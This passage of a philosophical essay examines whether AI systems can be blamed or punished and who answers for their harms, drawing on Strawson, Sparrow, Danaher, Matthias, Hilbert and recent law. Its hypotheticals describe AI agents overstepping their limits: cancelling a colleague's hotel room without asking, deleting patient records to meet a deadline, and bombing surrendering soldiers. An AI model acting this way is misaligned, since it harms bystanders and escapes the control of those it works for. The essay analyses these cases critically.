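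His point about commitments is easier to test. He says that a model may write that one ought to keep promises, later write a justification for breaking them, and have no capacity to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves, but we can hold them to what they said. To test whether an agent can keep a commitment, a tester could get it to promise a user not to contact a journalist, then give it a task that contacting her would make much easier. A committed agent would refuse or ask the user to release it from the promise. It would contact her if the user agreed, and if it broke the promise, it would acknowledge having made it. If the promise had only made the agent less likely to write the journalist's name, the agent might keep avoiding her even after the user released it.

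### Keshet's reply to functionalists

Functionalists hold that a state is a belief because of what it does, including how it combines with other states, and not because of what it is made of. If they are right, a neural network could have beliefs as real as a person's. Keshet replies that a model's inputs and outputs might match a person's even if its states meant nothing to it and its outputs were not commitments.

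This is a good reply to someone who thinks that behaviour is enough for having beliefs. Block's example of a machine that answers by looking up stored conversations supports the same point. But functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. They can agree that Block's machine has no beliefs, since none of its states does the job of a belief, and still say that a network has beliefs if changing its representation of a spider to one of an ant changes what it concludes. Keshet needs to say what is missing from a network whose inner states do all the same jobs as a person's.

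Keshet says that the states must be meaningful for the system itself. That could mean that the system can use them to guide what it does and to notice and correct its mistakes. Researchers can look for these abilities, and premise 4 would then depend on what they found. Or it could mean that the system must experience something, as he suggests when he says that the thermometer does not experience temperature. In that case, the real objection is that language models are not conscious.

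### Whether a moral agent has to feel anything

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that algorithms are neither autonomous nor accountable, because they feel nothing. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically just like a person but has no experiences. Véliz calls algorithms a kind of functional moral zombie because they can do some of what a moral agent does without feeling anything. On her view, you have to know what pain is like to understand what it means to inflict it. She argues that a system without feelings could have a list of values ranked by number, but nothing would matter to it, so it could not act for moral reasons.

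Dennett's point about cold-blooded murderers does not refute Véliz, because such murderers can still feel pain and know what it is like. People born unable to feel physical pain are a harder case. They can learn from others that burns hurt, and it would be wrong of them to burn someone. Véliz could reply that they have felt fear, grief and other kinds of suffering, so they have some idea of what they would be inflicting. Every human being who can reason has felt something, so we have no ordinary case to test her claim against.

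Even if the zombie's understanding would lack something, it may not need the missing part to be responsible. Suppose it knows that burning people makes them scream and ruins their lives, and that they would do almost anything to avoid it, and it burns someone to save itself a minute's work. It seems to know enough to see that it should not. Véliz would say that it knows this only as we might know the rules of a game we have no interest in playing.

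In *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, Powers (2013) denies that moral agency requires consciousness. He argues that a computer could be a moral agent if it had intentional states of its own and these caused it to act. He defines a moral agent as anything that acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit someone whose interests count morally. This definition looks too broad, because it includes a tiger that harms a villager for its own reasons. Powers also expects moral computers to recognise and value other beings, and adding this to the definition would exclude the tiger.

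In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders (2004) argue that a moral agent does not need a mind. In their view, whether something is an agent depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the set of features we choose to observe. At a suitable level, an agent is something that interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without outside prompting, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if it can also cause moral good or harm. They say that a moral agent without mental states can be accountable but not responsible. By "accountable" they mean roughly that the harm comes from the agent, so it is what should be corrected or removed. This is weaker than answerability, because it doesn't require that anyone be able to demand a justification from the agent.

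Floridi and Sanders's account is useful when we want to stop a harm quickly. If a program is deleting hospital records, we can identify it as the source and disconnect it without first deciding whether it has beliefs. But calling the program a moral agent may suggest that it is at fault, which they do not claim.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that the choice of level hides what controls a program. To a user, the program may seem to adapt and make up its own mind, while its designer can see that a fixed table controls everything it does. The paper concludes that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. An AI agent whose weights no longer change looks like a program with a fixed table. However, no designer chose what each weight does, so it is less clear that the designer is responsible for everything the agent does.

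### Systems with and without mediating states

We can compare the positions by applying each to two systems trained by reward. The first has no mediating states, like the learner that kept handing over its wallet after the guns were empty. The second has beliefs and goals that guide what it does.

| Position | System with mediating states | System without them |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett | Could be blameworthy if it can also examine its own beliefs and desires and listen to reason, unless it has an excuse | Not blameworthy |
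| Fischer and Ravizza | Responsible if the process behind its action is its own and responds to reasons, including moral ones | Not responsible, because it does not recognise reasons |
| List | May have free will, but is not responsible unless it can also think morally | No free will, so not responsible |
| Keshet | Not responsible unless the states are meaningful to it and it makes commitments | Not responsible |
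| Véliz | Not a moral agent unless it is sentient | Not a moral agent |
| Powers | A moral agent if its own reasons lead it to harm or benefit someone | Not a moral agent |
| Floridi and Sanders | Can be accountable, but its beliefs and goals are not what makes it so | Can be accountable, but not responsible |

Everyone in the table accepts the first premise of Dennett's argument against Skinner, that a system without mediating states cannot be blameworthy. They disagree about what else a system needs. Developers could in principle build an agent that reconsiders its own goals, recognises moral reasons in new situations and keeps its promises, and testers could check each ability by changing the circumstances. Such an agent would meet much of what Dennett, List, and Fischer and Ravizza require. It would not satisfy Véliz, because a moral zombie could pass the same tests.

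## What blame and punishment would do to an AI system

Suppose developers built an agent that could reconsider its goals, recognise moral reasons and keep its promises, and it then hurt someone. People might be right to blame it, but it isn't obvious what blaming it would involve. We can tell a person off, stop trusting them, fine them or lock them up. A developer who dislikes what an AI system did usually just changes the system, and whether that counts as blame depends on what blame is for.

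### Reasoning with someone and managing them

In *Freedom and Resentment* (1962, reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*), P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes we can take toward people. When we take the participant attitude, we treat someone as a person we may resent, thank, forgive or argue with. When we take the objective attitude, we treat them as something to manage, cure or train. The objective attitude need not be cold, since a nurse may pity or even love a patient with severe delusions. But Strawson says that if your attitude toward someone is wholly objective, you can fight them, though you can't quarrel with them, and you can only pretend to reason with them.

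Some excuses cover a single act, while others exempt someone from the demands we usually make of people. If we learn that "she didn't know you were standing there", we stop resenting her for that injury but still treat her as a responsible adult. "He's only a child" is offered as a reason not to make the usual demands on him at all. Similarly, a developer who says that an agent opened a private file because someone had mislabelled it is excusing one act. A developer who says that the agent is only a program is giving us a reason not to resent it for anything.

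We sometimes take the objective attitude to ordinary adults too. A manager who is tired of arguing with a colleague may start working round him instead. Strawson thought people could not keep up this attitude with everyone. Developers can easily keep it up with AI systems, because managing them is their job. But the manager could still have reasoned with his colleague, and the developers' attitude likewise doesn't show that nobody could reason with an AI system.

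Parents mix the two attitudes. Strawson says that punishing a child is both like and unlike punishing an adult, because the child is gradually becoming someone who can hold moral attitudes and be the object of them. A toddler's apology is partly practice, and one could see an AI agent's apologies the same way. But a child normally matures through such exchanges, while an agent with fixed weights does not, however many it has.

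### Three accounts of what blame is for

On one account, blame expresses resentment that someone deserves. Strawson thought we demand a reasonable degree of goodwill from one another, and that making this demand means being prone to resentment when people ignore it. When we are indignant with someone, we partly withdraw our own goodwill and become readier to let them suffer, and he saw punishment as part of the same set of attitudes. An AI agent that deleted a stranger's files because it gave no weight to her interests would be a better target for resentment than one that misread a filename. But if the agent could not suffer, it would be pointless to become readier to let it suffer.

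Watson thinks one might reject retribution and keep the idea of responsibility, but he finds it hard to say what would be left of a criminal's responsibility if retributive attitudes towards him were never appropriate.

Others think that to blame someone is to demand an answer from them. The wrongdoer can reply by justifying the act or by admitting fault. Strawson says that when you ask for forgiveness, you acknowledge that people could properly resent your attitude, and you disown it for the future. An agent could be blamed in this way if it could understand the complaint and give the reasons that had really guided it, perhaps even if it felt nothing. An agent that had merely learned to produce apologies would not be disowning anything.

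Watson describes watching a documentary about an American Nazi and loathing the man, although he suspected that no moral argument could change the man's mind. That suspicion made him loathe the man more. If Watson's blame was fitting, blame can't always be an invitation to reply, and an AI system's inability to respond to criticism would not by itself exempt it from blame.

The third account is that blame improves future conduct. Clark (2006), in *Holding Mechanisms Responsible*, imagines a robot that rudely cuts in front of a guest to fetch its owner a drink. The owner says "no, robot, no!", which triggers a circuit that makes the robot less likely to do it again. Clark says the owner is holding the robot responsible in a primitive sense, even if the robot isn't conscious. Any system trained by reward, including Skinner's pigeon, could be blamed in this sense.

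### The same rebuke as words and as a number

Suppose an AI agent books travel for a company. The hotel is full, so the agent uses its access to the company's bookings to cancel the room of a colleague, Priya, and gives it to its user. The user finds out and writes, "You cancelled Priya's room, and she had nowhere to sleep. You should have asked her."

The rebuke becomes part of the agent's input, along with the record of what it did. If the network represents what the rebuke means, it may now represent the cancellation as something that left a person without a bed. This changes the probabilities of its next words and actions. It may apologise, look for another room for Priya, and ask before it moves anyone's dinner reservation that evening. Its weights do not change. When the conversation ends, the rebuke has no further effect unless the agent has saved a note about it and reads that note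 next time.

The user could test whether the agent took the rebuke as a reason by telling it that he was wrong and Priya had already asked the hotel to cancel. An agent that had understood the complaint would see that it no longer applied. If the agent kept apologising and became reluctant to cancel even rooms that nobody wanted, the scolding would have worked more like one of Dennett's short-circuits, which change behaviour without being taken in as information.

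Now suppose the user says nothing, and a rater working for the developer later reads the record and gives the attempt a reward of −1. Suppose also that the agent has one adjustable weight, a learning rate of 0.5 and a baseline of zero, and that it cancels a colleague's room in 30% of such situations. The policy-gradient rule changes the weight by 0.5 × (−1) × (1 − 0.3) = −0.35, which lowers the probability of cancelling from 30% to about 23%.

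This calculation includes nothing about Priya. The reward would have been the same if the rater had objected to the price of the room or pressed the wrong key. The agent also cannot reply that Priya had already cancelled. In a real network, a penalty on the whole attempt would make everything the agent did in it less likely, including its honest report that it had cancelled the room. A single penalty does not distinguish the cancelling from the reporting, though training on enough varied examples might.

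Rebuking an AI system in words is more like blaming a person, and giving it a negative reward is more like conditioning a pigeon, though neither comparison is exact. A rebuke usually gives a person a reason and also changes her, because she understands it and remembers it. A developer can do either of these to an AI system without the other. Many penalties together might teach a network to recognise people's needs as reasons, much as stickers and praise can help make a child considerate. The penalties would then have helped produce an agent that people could reason with, even though no single penalty had given it a reason.

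### Whether improving conduct is enough

Clark thinks we can justly hold people responsible only if they have the capacities that let moral norms control them. He says young children and the insane lack these capacities. But young children do respond to rewards and sanctions, as do pigeons and Clark's robot. When you mark an email as junk, your spam filter becomes less likely to let similar messages through, but nobody would say you had blamed the filter. If blame is only a way of improving conduct, we can't distinguish blame from adjustment.

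A defender of the account could say that blame improves conduct specifically by getting someone to recognise a reason. The words to the travel agent would then count as blame, but the number would not. This would also bring the account much closer to the view that blame demands an answer, since recognising the reason would matter as much as the improvement.

People also sometimes blame someone whose conduct it is too late to improve. If a dying man admits that he betrayed his friends to the police years ago, they may blame him even though he will never have another chance to betray anyone. Their blame might deter other people, but that isn't why they are angry with him. Strawson accepted that condemnation and punishment are useful, but thought that explaining them by their usefulness alone leaves out something vital.

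Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that holding a language model responsible would require something like a penalty meant to shape its future behaviour. Improving the model seems to count as such a penalty only trivially, and we would first have to decide what its best behaviour would be. Dai also asks what we should do if a model already behaves as well as its makers' standard allows and still causes harm. That standard would require no correction, but the injured person would still have a complaint.

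### Sparrow on punishing a machine

The best-known argument that machines cannot be punished concerns war. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. Nobody has made a targeting error or given a confusing order. The machine has reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, but none that would justify the attack. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

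Sparrow argues that the more autonomous a weapon is, the less fair it is to blame its programmers or the officer who sent it, because the programmers could not predict or control what it would learn to do and the officer's orders did not determine its choice. The only remaining candidate for blame is the machine. Sparrow thinks we can hold something morally responsible only if we can at least imagine punishing it, and that punishment must make its target suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, restrain it, send shocks through the electrodes with which it senses damage, or destroy it. This might satisfy our desire for revenge, but it would not be punishment if the robot did not suffer.

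The suffering must also matter to us. If we punished the aircraft and then discovered that another one nearby had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged the one we punished. Sparrow sees a paradox here, because the point of using machines was to spare soldiers' lives, but if a machine could suffer in this way, its death would matter as much as a soldier's.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child soldier makes enough of his own decisions that his commander does not control him, but the child doesn't understand enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow thinks a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each killing, so he concludes that it would be unethical to use weapons when nobody can be responsible for the deaths they cause.

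His argument depends on a close connection between responsibility and punishment. He allows that a criminal can be responsible even if we can't punish him, for example because we can't catch him, as long as punishment would be appropriate. But people also blame each other when punishment seems inappropriate. A woman who tells her brother he was wrong to read her letters may want an explanation but not want him to suffer. If that is blame, a machine's inability to suffer does not by itself show that nobody could blame it.

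### Replacing punishment with retraining and threats

*Punishing Robots* accepts that a machine without feelings can't suffer retribution, but argues that Sparrow gives this too much weight. Retribution is one of the four aims of punishment it lists, along with stopping an offender from doing further harm, rehabilitation and deterrence. We can stop a weapon by switching it off, and rehabilitate it by reprogramming or retraining it. To deter it, *Punishing Robots* proposes threatening its goals instead of its comfort.

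Suppose a robot wants a human reviewer to declare its mission a success. Its orders are to clear a house of armed opponents, with a warning that the reviewer is 90% likely to declare the mission a failure if the robot kills anyone unarmed. Killing an unarmed person then leaves it with at most a 10% chance of success, so it will kill one only if its chance of success would otherwise be below 10%.

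These orders are flawed because killing a second unarmed person carries no extra penalty once one has been killed. A better order could correct this, but it is harder to make sure that the robot has the goal the order relies on. Rewarding a system for success during training does not guarantee that success becomes its goal. The system also has to understand the threat before it acts. If it never represented the possibility of being penalised, a later penalty that changes its weights cannot have deterred it.

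Calling retraining "rehabilitation" also overstates what it does. A prisoner in an anger management course can argue with the teacher and come to agree. Direct reprogramming is closer to what Dennett's surgeon does in implanting a belief in honesty in hardened criminals. Reprogramming may make a weapon safe, which is an excellent reason to do it, without teaching the weapon that it did anything wrong.

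The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* proposes "machine guilt", an internal state that represents that the machine did something wrong and how serious it was, and that makes the machine revise how it judges similar actions. Criticism from people would trigger the state, and the machine would not have to feel pain. Machine guilt imitates a human response to blame better than a negative reward does, because a reward can change a network's weights without anything in the network representing a wrong. But the essay assumes that the machine's moral abilities extend only to its own job. A weapon might therefore learn that it must not shoot people who are surrendering, but not understand why that matters.

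*Punishing Robots* concludes that only retribution would be missing, and that its absence could not outweigh the lives autonomous weapons might save. Countries have often given up retribution for peace, as the Allies did when they granted Emperor Hirohito immunity. This is a strong reply if the objection is that criminals ought to suffer. But Sparrow also says that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why, and retraining a weapon does not tell them.

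### Danaher and the wish for retribution

John Danaher argues in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) that as robots do more of our work, people will more often want to punish someone when nobody deserves punishment. When someone is hurt, people look for a culprit and want to punish them in proportion to their fault, even when they lose something by doing so. Robots will cause more and more harm, but they will lack the mental capacities that deserved punishment requires, and their makers will often have neither intended the harm nor been reckless about it. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, and distinguishes it from the problem of who pays compensation, which he thinks the law can solve more easily.

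A strict believer in retribution might say that there is no gap, because nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. Danaher agrees that this follows, but he worries that frustrated people may scapegoat a programmer, or lose confidence in the courts and take the law into their own hands. After a self-driving car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres. *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (Kraaijeveld, 2019) describes these attacks as apparent retaliation.

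One way to fill the gap would be to announce in advance that a company's senior managers will answer for what its robots do, as commanders answer for their troops. But such a rule will sometimes punish the wrong person. Danaher cites Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whom the Americans executed after the Second World War for his troops' crimes, although his communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

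Kraaijeveld thinks that when no one is to blame, we should try to control the wish for retribution, as we do with unwanted biases. He draws on an evolutionary argument that anger may have evolved because angry people deterred others from harming them. If so, anger would make punishment seem right in itself whether or not it was. The feeling is therefore poor evidence that punishment has any value apart from its results. This argument seems to apply equally to anger at human culprits, though believers in retribution may have other arguments. It also doesn't undermine Danaher's prediction, since people often act on feelings they have no good reason to trust.

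### A thousand copies of one agent

Someone who wants to blame an AI system also has to decide whether to blame the weights, the running copy that did the harm, or the character the model presents to users. We rarely face this choice with people, because each person has one body, one past and, usually, one personality.

Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of a record-keeping agent, all with the same weights. Each copy has its own task and notes. One of them, working for a clinic, deletes four patients' histories to finish a tidying job before a deadline, and records the deletion in its notes. The company copies this agent, including its notes, so that investigators can question the copy. Then it restores the clinic's agent to a version saved the day before. A week later, the company retrains the weights with a penalty for deleting records and installs the new weights in all thousand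 agents.

The investigators' copy has notes that read like its own memories of deleting the histories, but it was not running at the time. If having these notes made a copy guilty, the company could make ten copies, and all ten would deserve punishment for one deletion. If only the original was guilty, two systems with the same weights and notes could differ in guilt just because they had been running on different computers. Our ideas about who deserves punishment assume that an offender has only one future self.

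The restored agent has no record of the deletion because it is in the state the agent was in before it happened. It is like a man brought back as he was the day before his crime, not a man who committed a crime and then forgot it. It has done nothing yet, although it might well delete the histories if it faced the same deadline. Anyone who wants to improve its conduct therefore has as much reason to change it as to change the agent that did the harm, but there is no reason to punish it if punishment has to be deserved.

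Suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an AI system on the same weights, and one copy deletes something it shouldn't have. The company restores a saved version, and that copy stops running. Blaming the weights means blaming something all the copies share, though 999 of them deleted nothing. If the weights gave each copy a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing this, we should expect about one deletion, and the copy that did it may have differed from the others only by bad luck. It therefore makes sense to correct the weights. But retraining them changes 999 agents that did no harm, and the one that did is no longer running.

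The company may keep the agent's name and friendly manner throughout. When a doctor complains, the retrained version might apologise for "what I did", although its only information about the deletion is her complaint. The apology is rather like one from a company's new spokesman. The same weights can also produce a polite assistant in one conversation and a ruthless debt collector in the next, depending on the prompt. Strawson observed that we feel less resentment towards someone who "wasn't himself" when he acted, because we don't attribute the act to the person he normally is. With such a model, it is hard to say which character would be "himself".

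The copy with the notes is the best one to ask for an explanation, if the notes are accurate. It is much harder to find anything that deserves to suffer. Sparrow excludes children from punishment partly because they can't understand how it is connected to their crime. The thousand retrained agents may be unable to make that connection either, because their new weights need not contain a record of what the penalty was for.

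### Experiments on blaming machines

Ordinary people are often willing to blame machines. In *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer gave 513 people a story about an agent that knowingly risked causing serious harm. The agent was a human, a group or a robot run by AI, and the harm either happened or did not. Participants blamed all three to a similar degree and attributed similar states of mind to them, including recklessness. They generally didn't take the option of saying that the robot "knew" about the risk only metaphorically. They also blamed the robot less when the harm happened than when it didn't, perhaps because they sensed that blaming it would let a human avoid blame.

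The experiments reviewed in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) give some support to that worry. A moral violation made participants judge the AI more harshly, but not the people behind it. Danaher points out that a company could exploit this by designing robots that attract blame.

Danaher also describes research from 2006 in which people held a delivery robot more responsible when it acted more independently, and blamed it less when it explained what it was doing. In a 2004 study, people considered robots less responsible the less human they looked. Danaher suspects that neither explanation nor appearance should matter. He is surely right about appearance, but if blame is a demand for an answer, explanation does matter, because a robot that explains itself has at least begun to answer.

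The Gradient reports that people tend to see robots as able to think and act but not to feel, and that they connect deserving punishment with the ability to act. Many people may therefore think that a robot can deserve punishment without being able to suffer, which Sparrow considers impossible. A survey can't settle whether they or Sparrow are right. Stuart and Kneer told their participants that the robot in the story knowingly ran the risk, so the answers show how people judge a robot that knows what it is doing, not whether any real robot does.

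People can also be wrong about who controls a robot in front of them. In a 2012 experiment that The Gradient describes, participants had to find seven objects while a robot called Robovie acted as judge. They all found at least seven, but Robovie insisted that they had found only five, and some of them argued with it. Afterwards, 65% of participants held Robovie at least partly accountable, while nobody said the same of a vending machine, and 71% believed that Robovie was acting entirely on its own. In fact, the experimenters were controlling it from out of sight and had decided on the wrong count before the game began.

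## Who answers when an AI system causes harm

The people who blamed Robovie for miscounting had better reason to blame the experimenters who were controlling it. When a machine has learned to do something that nobody chose, there may be nobody better to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that learning machines will cause some harms for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Sparrow later developed a version of this worry about weapons, and Danaher developed one about punishment.

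### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias, a philosopher and former programmer, begins with ordinary products. A manufacturer explains what a product will do, and anyone who uses it as intended takes responsibility for the results. If you burn down your house with a candle, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because you had no reason to expect that. Responsibility goes to whoever had control, but sometimes nobody has it. Matthias imagines a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is to blame and society bears the loss.

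He then considers office elevators that learn from a building's traffic how to shorten people's waits. One of them leaves an executive standing on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at great cost to his company. The manufacturer can reply that the elevator had changed its own settings since installation, so nobody at the factory could have predicted this. Nobody in the building could have predicted it either. The argument comes to something like this:

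1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict what it will do, or step in when it goes wrong.
3. With some learning machines, neither the makers nor the users can do this.
4. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that these machines cause.

Training by reward matters most to premise 3. Other neural networks usually learn first and work afterwards, so their makers can test the finished product. A reinforcement learner, as Matthias describes it, keeps experimenting while it works. The elevators have to adapt when a conference fills the 34th floor for a week, and again when it ends. Because they learn by trial and error, they will make some errors however well the engineers do their job. Engineers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible, but that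 doesn't help them predict how long the executive will wait on Tuesday.

Most of today's AI agents have fixed weights once they are in use, so this reason for premise 3 does not apply to them. Another reason for the premise is that developers can test a finished agent in only a tiny fraction of the situations it may meet. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) cites an estimate that a single full-length prompt to the now-obsolete GPT-4 could take about 10^640,000 different forms. Matthias also thought that people could find out what a network had learned only by testing its behaviour. Researchers can now read and change some of what a network has learned, as they did with the Sokoban player's routes, but not nearly enough to predict everything an agent will do.

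Premise 2 is easier to doubt. The owner of a bad-tempered dog may be unable to predict which visitor it will bite, and may be too far away to stop it, but he could have shut it in the kitchen. Matthias mentions in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without a proper warning, but sets this aside as a different point. Most replies to Matthias start from that point and look for an earlier decision that somebody controlled.

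An earlier decision is easiest to criticise when people could foresee the kind of harm it might cause. Elevator makers know that elevators sometimes keep people waiting. Suppose instead that the elevators learn that one woman leaves the 34th floor at nine every night, and one of them starts going up a few minutes early. A man stalking her watches the lobby display and works out when she will be alone. Suppose also that nobody in the industry had ever thought that elevators could reveal a person's movements. Nobody foresaw this kind of harm, so the case is a harder test for the replies than the executive's missed meeting.

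### Pressing the start button

Calderonio (2025), in *The Start Button Problem*, argues that people keep control of AI systems because no system does anything until somebody starts it. He imagines a car factory run entirely by robots. A person presses a button, and the robots work until they have finished a car or failed. One day a part is missing, so the robots make a substitute out of other parts. The car works but differs from the design. In Calderonio's view, the robots were carrying out a program that allowed for adapting, not making a decision. He argues that the factory cannot refuse to start, unlike a person, who can stay in bed when an alarm clock goes off. He also argues that an AI system always needs someone's input, whereas children eventually leave their parents' care.

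Calderonio applies this to an officer who sends out an autonomous weapon that then kills the wrong person. The officer could have chosen not to activate the weapon, and could foresee that it might make mistakes when acting by itself. Calderonio therefore concludes that people can fairly blame the officer.

But control over whether something happens is different from control over what happens. A woman who starts a bus company controls whether there are any buses, but not whether one of her drivers hits a cyclist years later. The accident would not have happened without her, but this makes her only part of its cause. Calderonio's argument therefore also depends on foreseeability, but we can foresee that nearly anything might make mistakes. The manager who switched on the elevators knew that they would sometimes go wrong, but that knowledge gave her no way to protect the woman on the 34th floor.

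Calderonio partly concedes this. He says it may be too much to put all the responsibility on the person who pressed the button when the factory does something they could neither foresee nor control. He claims only to narrow the gap. His argument works better when the person knows of a particular danger and presses the button anyway. It also doesn't depend on the claim that machines are not agents. An officer who gives soldiers a reckless order is responsible for giving it, even though the soldiers are agents who could have refused.

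### Choosing the reward

Hilbert, who studies communication at the University of California, Davis, also considers the decisions people make before they start a system. Before a system can learn anything, somebody has to choose what it will learn to do well, for example by writing a reward function. People then choose its training data, decide who may use it and with what safeguards, give it instructions, and decide what to do when they hear that it has caused harm. Hilbert thinks each of these people is responsible according to how specific their intention was and what they knew or should have known.

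One of his examples is an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra care. Its designers had it predict the cost of patients' care instead of how ill they were. As a result, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same help. The designers' choice of what to predict explains this disparity, whether or not they intended it.

Hilbert compares training a model to making a die with an enormous number of sides. The manufacturer chooses the die but not which side lands up. Suppose an ordinary die causes damage whenever it lands on six five times in a row. The chance of this in any five rolls is (1/6)^5, or about 0.013%. A manufacturer that sells a million of these dice can expect about 129 buyers to suffer the damage in their first five rolls. It can foresee this damage even though it cannot know which buyers will suffer it.

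This is a good answer to the case of the executive. Hilbert requires only that somebody's deliberate decisions made this *category* of harm a foreseeable risk, and we can know that elevators cause delays without predicting a particular one. The stalking case is harder because the answer depends on how broadly we describe the category. It was foreseeable that a product would put someone in danger, but not that an elevator would tell a stalker when a woman would be alone. If we always choose the broad description, nobody can be excused on the grounds that a harm was unforeseeable, but if we choose the narrow one, nobody is to blame for what happened to the first victim. Hilbert's view handles the second victim better, because he thinks companies have a continuing duty to correct a system once they know what it is doing.

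Hilbert also concludes that the machine's outputs express the intentions of the people who made and used it, and that this would change only if a system replaced its own objectives with ones no human had influenced. This doesn't follow. Parents choose their daughter's first language and her school, but her intentions are still hers. A trained network also doesn't necessarily have the goal that its reward function describes.

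Hilbert supports his view with Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means you take to your end. But when an AI agent finds its own way to a high score, its developers have not chosen the means. If anyone chose them, the agent did, so Anscombe's remark gives more reason to say that the agent intended the harm than that its developers did. The developers may still be at fault for carelessness.

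### Owing an answer without being at fault

A person can owe an explanation for a harm even if they were not careless, as with the research-group head whose AI agent leaks a confidential email. David Shoemaker, an American philosopher, has objected that people are answerable for an act only if they had the opportunity to respond to the reasons against it, and that there is no such opportunity when the harm is unforeseeable. Baum and colleagues, following earlier work by one of them, Maximilian Kiener, reply that there was an opportunity beforehand, because taking precautions against a type of harm is a way of responding to the reasons against it. Anyone whose role requires such precautions therefore has to answer when the harm occurs, however good the precautions were.

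The person answering for the agent can justify what it did, or admit that it was wrong but offer an excuse. She can also deny that the agent caused the harm, or say that her role did not require her to guard against it. If none of these is true, she should apologise. Baum and colleagues add that only some people are entitled to demand an answer, such as a student who has lost her supervision because the agent kept declining her meeting requests. The student is still entitled to an answer even if nobody can work out why the agent declined.

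On this account, the woman on the 34th floor could demand an explanation from the building's manager. If the manager's job includes keeping people in the building safe, the manager has to answer, even though nobody had thought of this danger. If the job is only to keep the elevators running, the manager can say the harm fell outside it. The result again depends on how broadly we describe the type of harm. But people often settle a job's duties in advance, so there is less room to choose a convenient description afterward.

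An explanation may matter a good deal to the woman, but it won't cover the cost of moving house. Baum and colleagues leave compensation to the law. They also limit their account to one person supervising one or more agents, and say it needs more work before it covers agents that act jointly or institutions that supervise them. Many of the cases that worry people now involve joint action, an institutional supervisor, or both.

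### How the law does without intent

Matthias discusses moral and legal responsibility together, but a court can often order someone to pay without finding that anyone, or anything, meant to cause harm. The most familiar basis for this is negligence. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), a California Legislature analysis of an AI bill, gives the example of a company that sells navigation software for self-driving cars after skipping recommended safety tests. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, speeds up instead of stopping, and badly injures a pedestrian. The pedestrian can win without proving what the software believed if she shows that the company owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that she suffered a loss.

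Under strict liability, an injured person would not have to show that the company was careless, but in a product claim she would normally have to show that the software was defective. A court may decide this by comparing the design's risks with its benefits.

Laws that require a state of mind are harder to apply. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. If a chatbot falsely accuses a public figure of crimes, and chatbots have no states of mind, the company behind it might escape a claim that a newspaper would lose. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, suggest two ways to prevent this. A court could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or it could ignore intention and ask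 whether the people who designed and used the program took reasonable care.

The law considers what human speakers had in mind partly to protect their freedom. People who feared having to pay for every honest mistake might stop speaking about public affairs. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's programs have no such freedom to protect, and that a company should not be able to lower its duty of care by replacing a human employee with an AI system. They would treat the false list like a defective product and ask whether the chatbot's designers had chosen the training material carefully, filtered and tested the output, and warned users. A person who wrote a prompt to get defamatory material about a public figure, without caring whether it was true, would still be liable in the ordinary way.

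Presuming an intention in this way differs from taking Dennett's intentional stance. If you predict a chess program's moves from what it seems to want, its next move may prove you wrong. A court that presumed an intention would not be predicting anything, and looking inside the program could not prove the court wrong, so the presumption would be no evidence that the program had mediating states. The proposal would still hold if researchers found real intentions in an AI agent, because the agent's users would still be putting other people at risk. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) does rely on experimental evidence that agents persist in their goals. It proposes a set of factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the system a legal person.

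The woman on the 34th floor might still get no money. A negligence claim would probably fail, because a reasonable manufacturer could not have foreseen the danger, and Ayres and Balkin's presumption covers only foreseeable consequences. She would have a better chance under strict liability if a court agreed that the elevators were defective. A compensation fund would be the most likely to pay her. Hilbert describes the American fund for vaccine injuries, which gets its money from a tax on every dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI could pay people like her without finding anyone at fault, though someone would have to decide which harms it covered.

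### Two new laws

California's AB 316 became law on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to lawsuits against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of other people and organisations.

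No court had yet ruled on the defence that the law abolishes. The California Legislature's analysis calls the bill "largely preemptive", and says that AI companies had so far defended themselves in other ways, for example by claiming that a chatbot's output is protected speech. TechNet, an association of technology executives, complained that the bill would in effect create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability and user error, but the final text expressly allows such arguments.

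AB 316 does not close Matthias's responsibility gap, because his case always rested on unpredictability and the law still lets defendants argue that they could not have foreseen the harm. The elevator company could not argue in a California court that it owed nothing because the elevator had acted by itself, but it could still say that nobody could have foreseen that an elevator would help a stalker.

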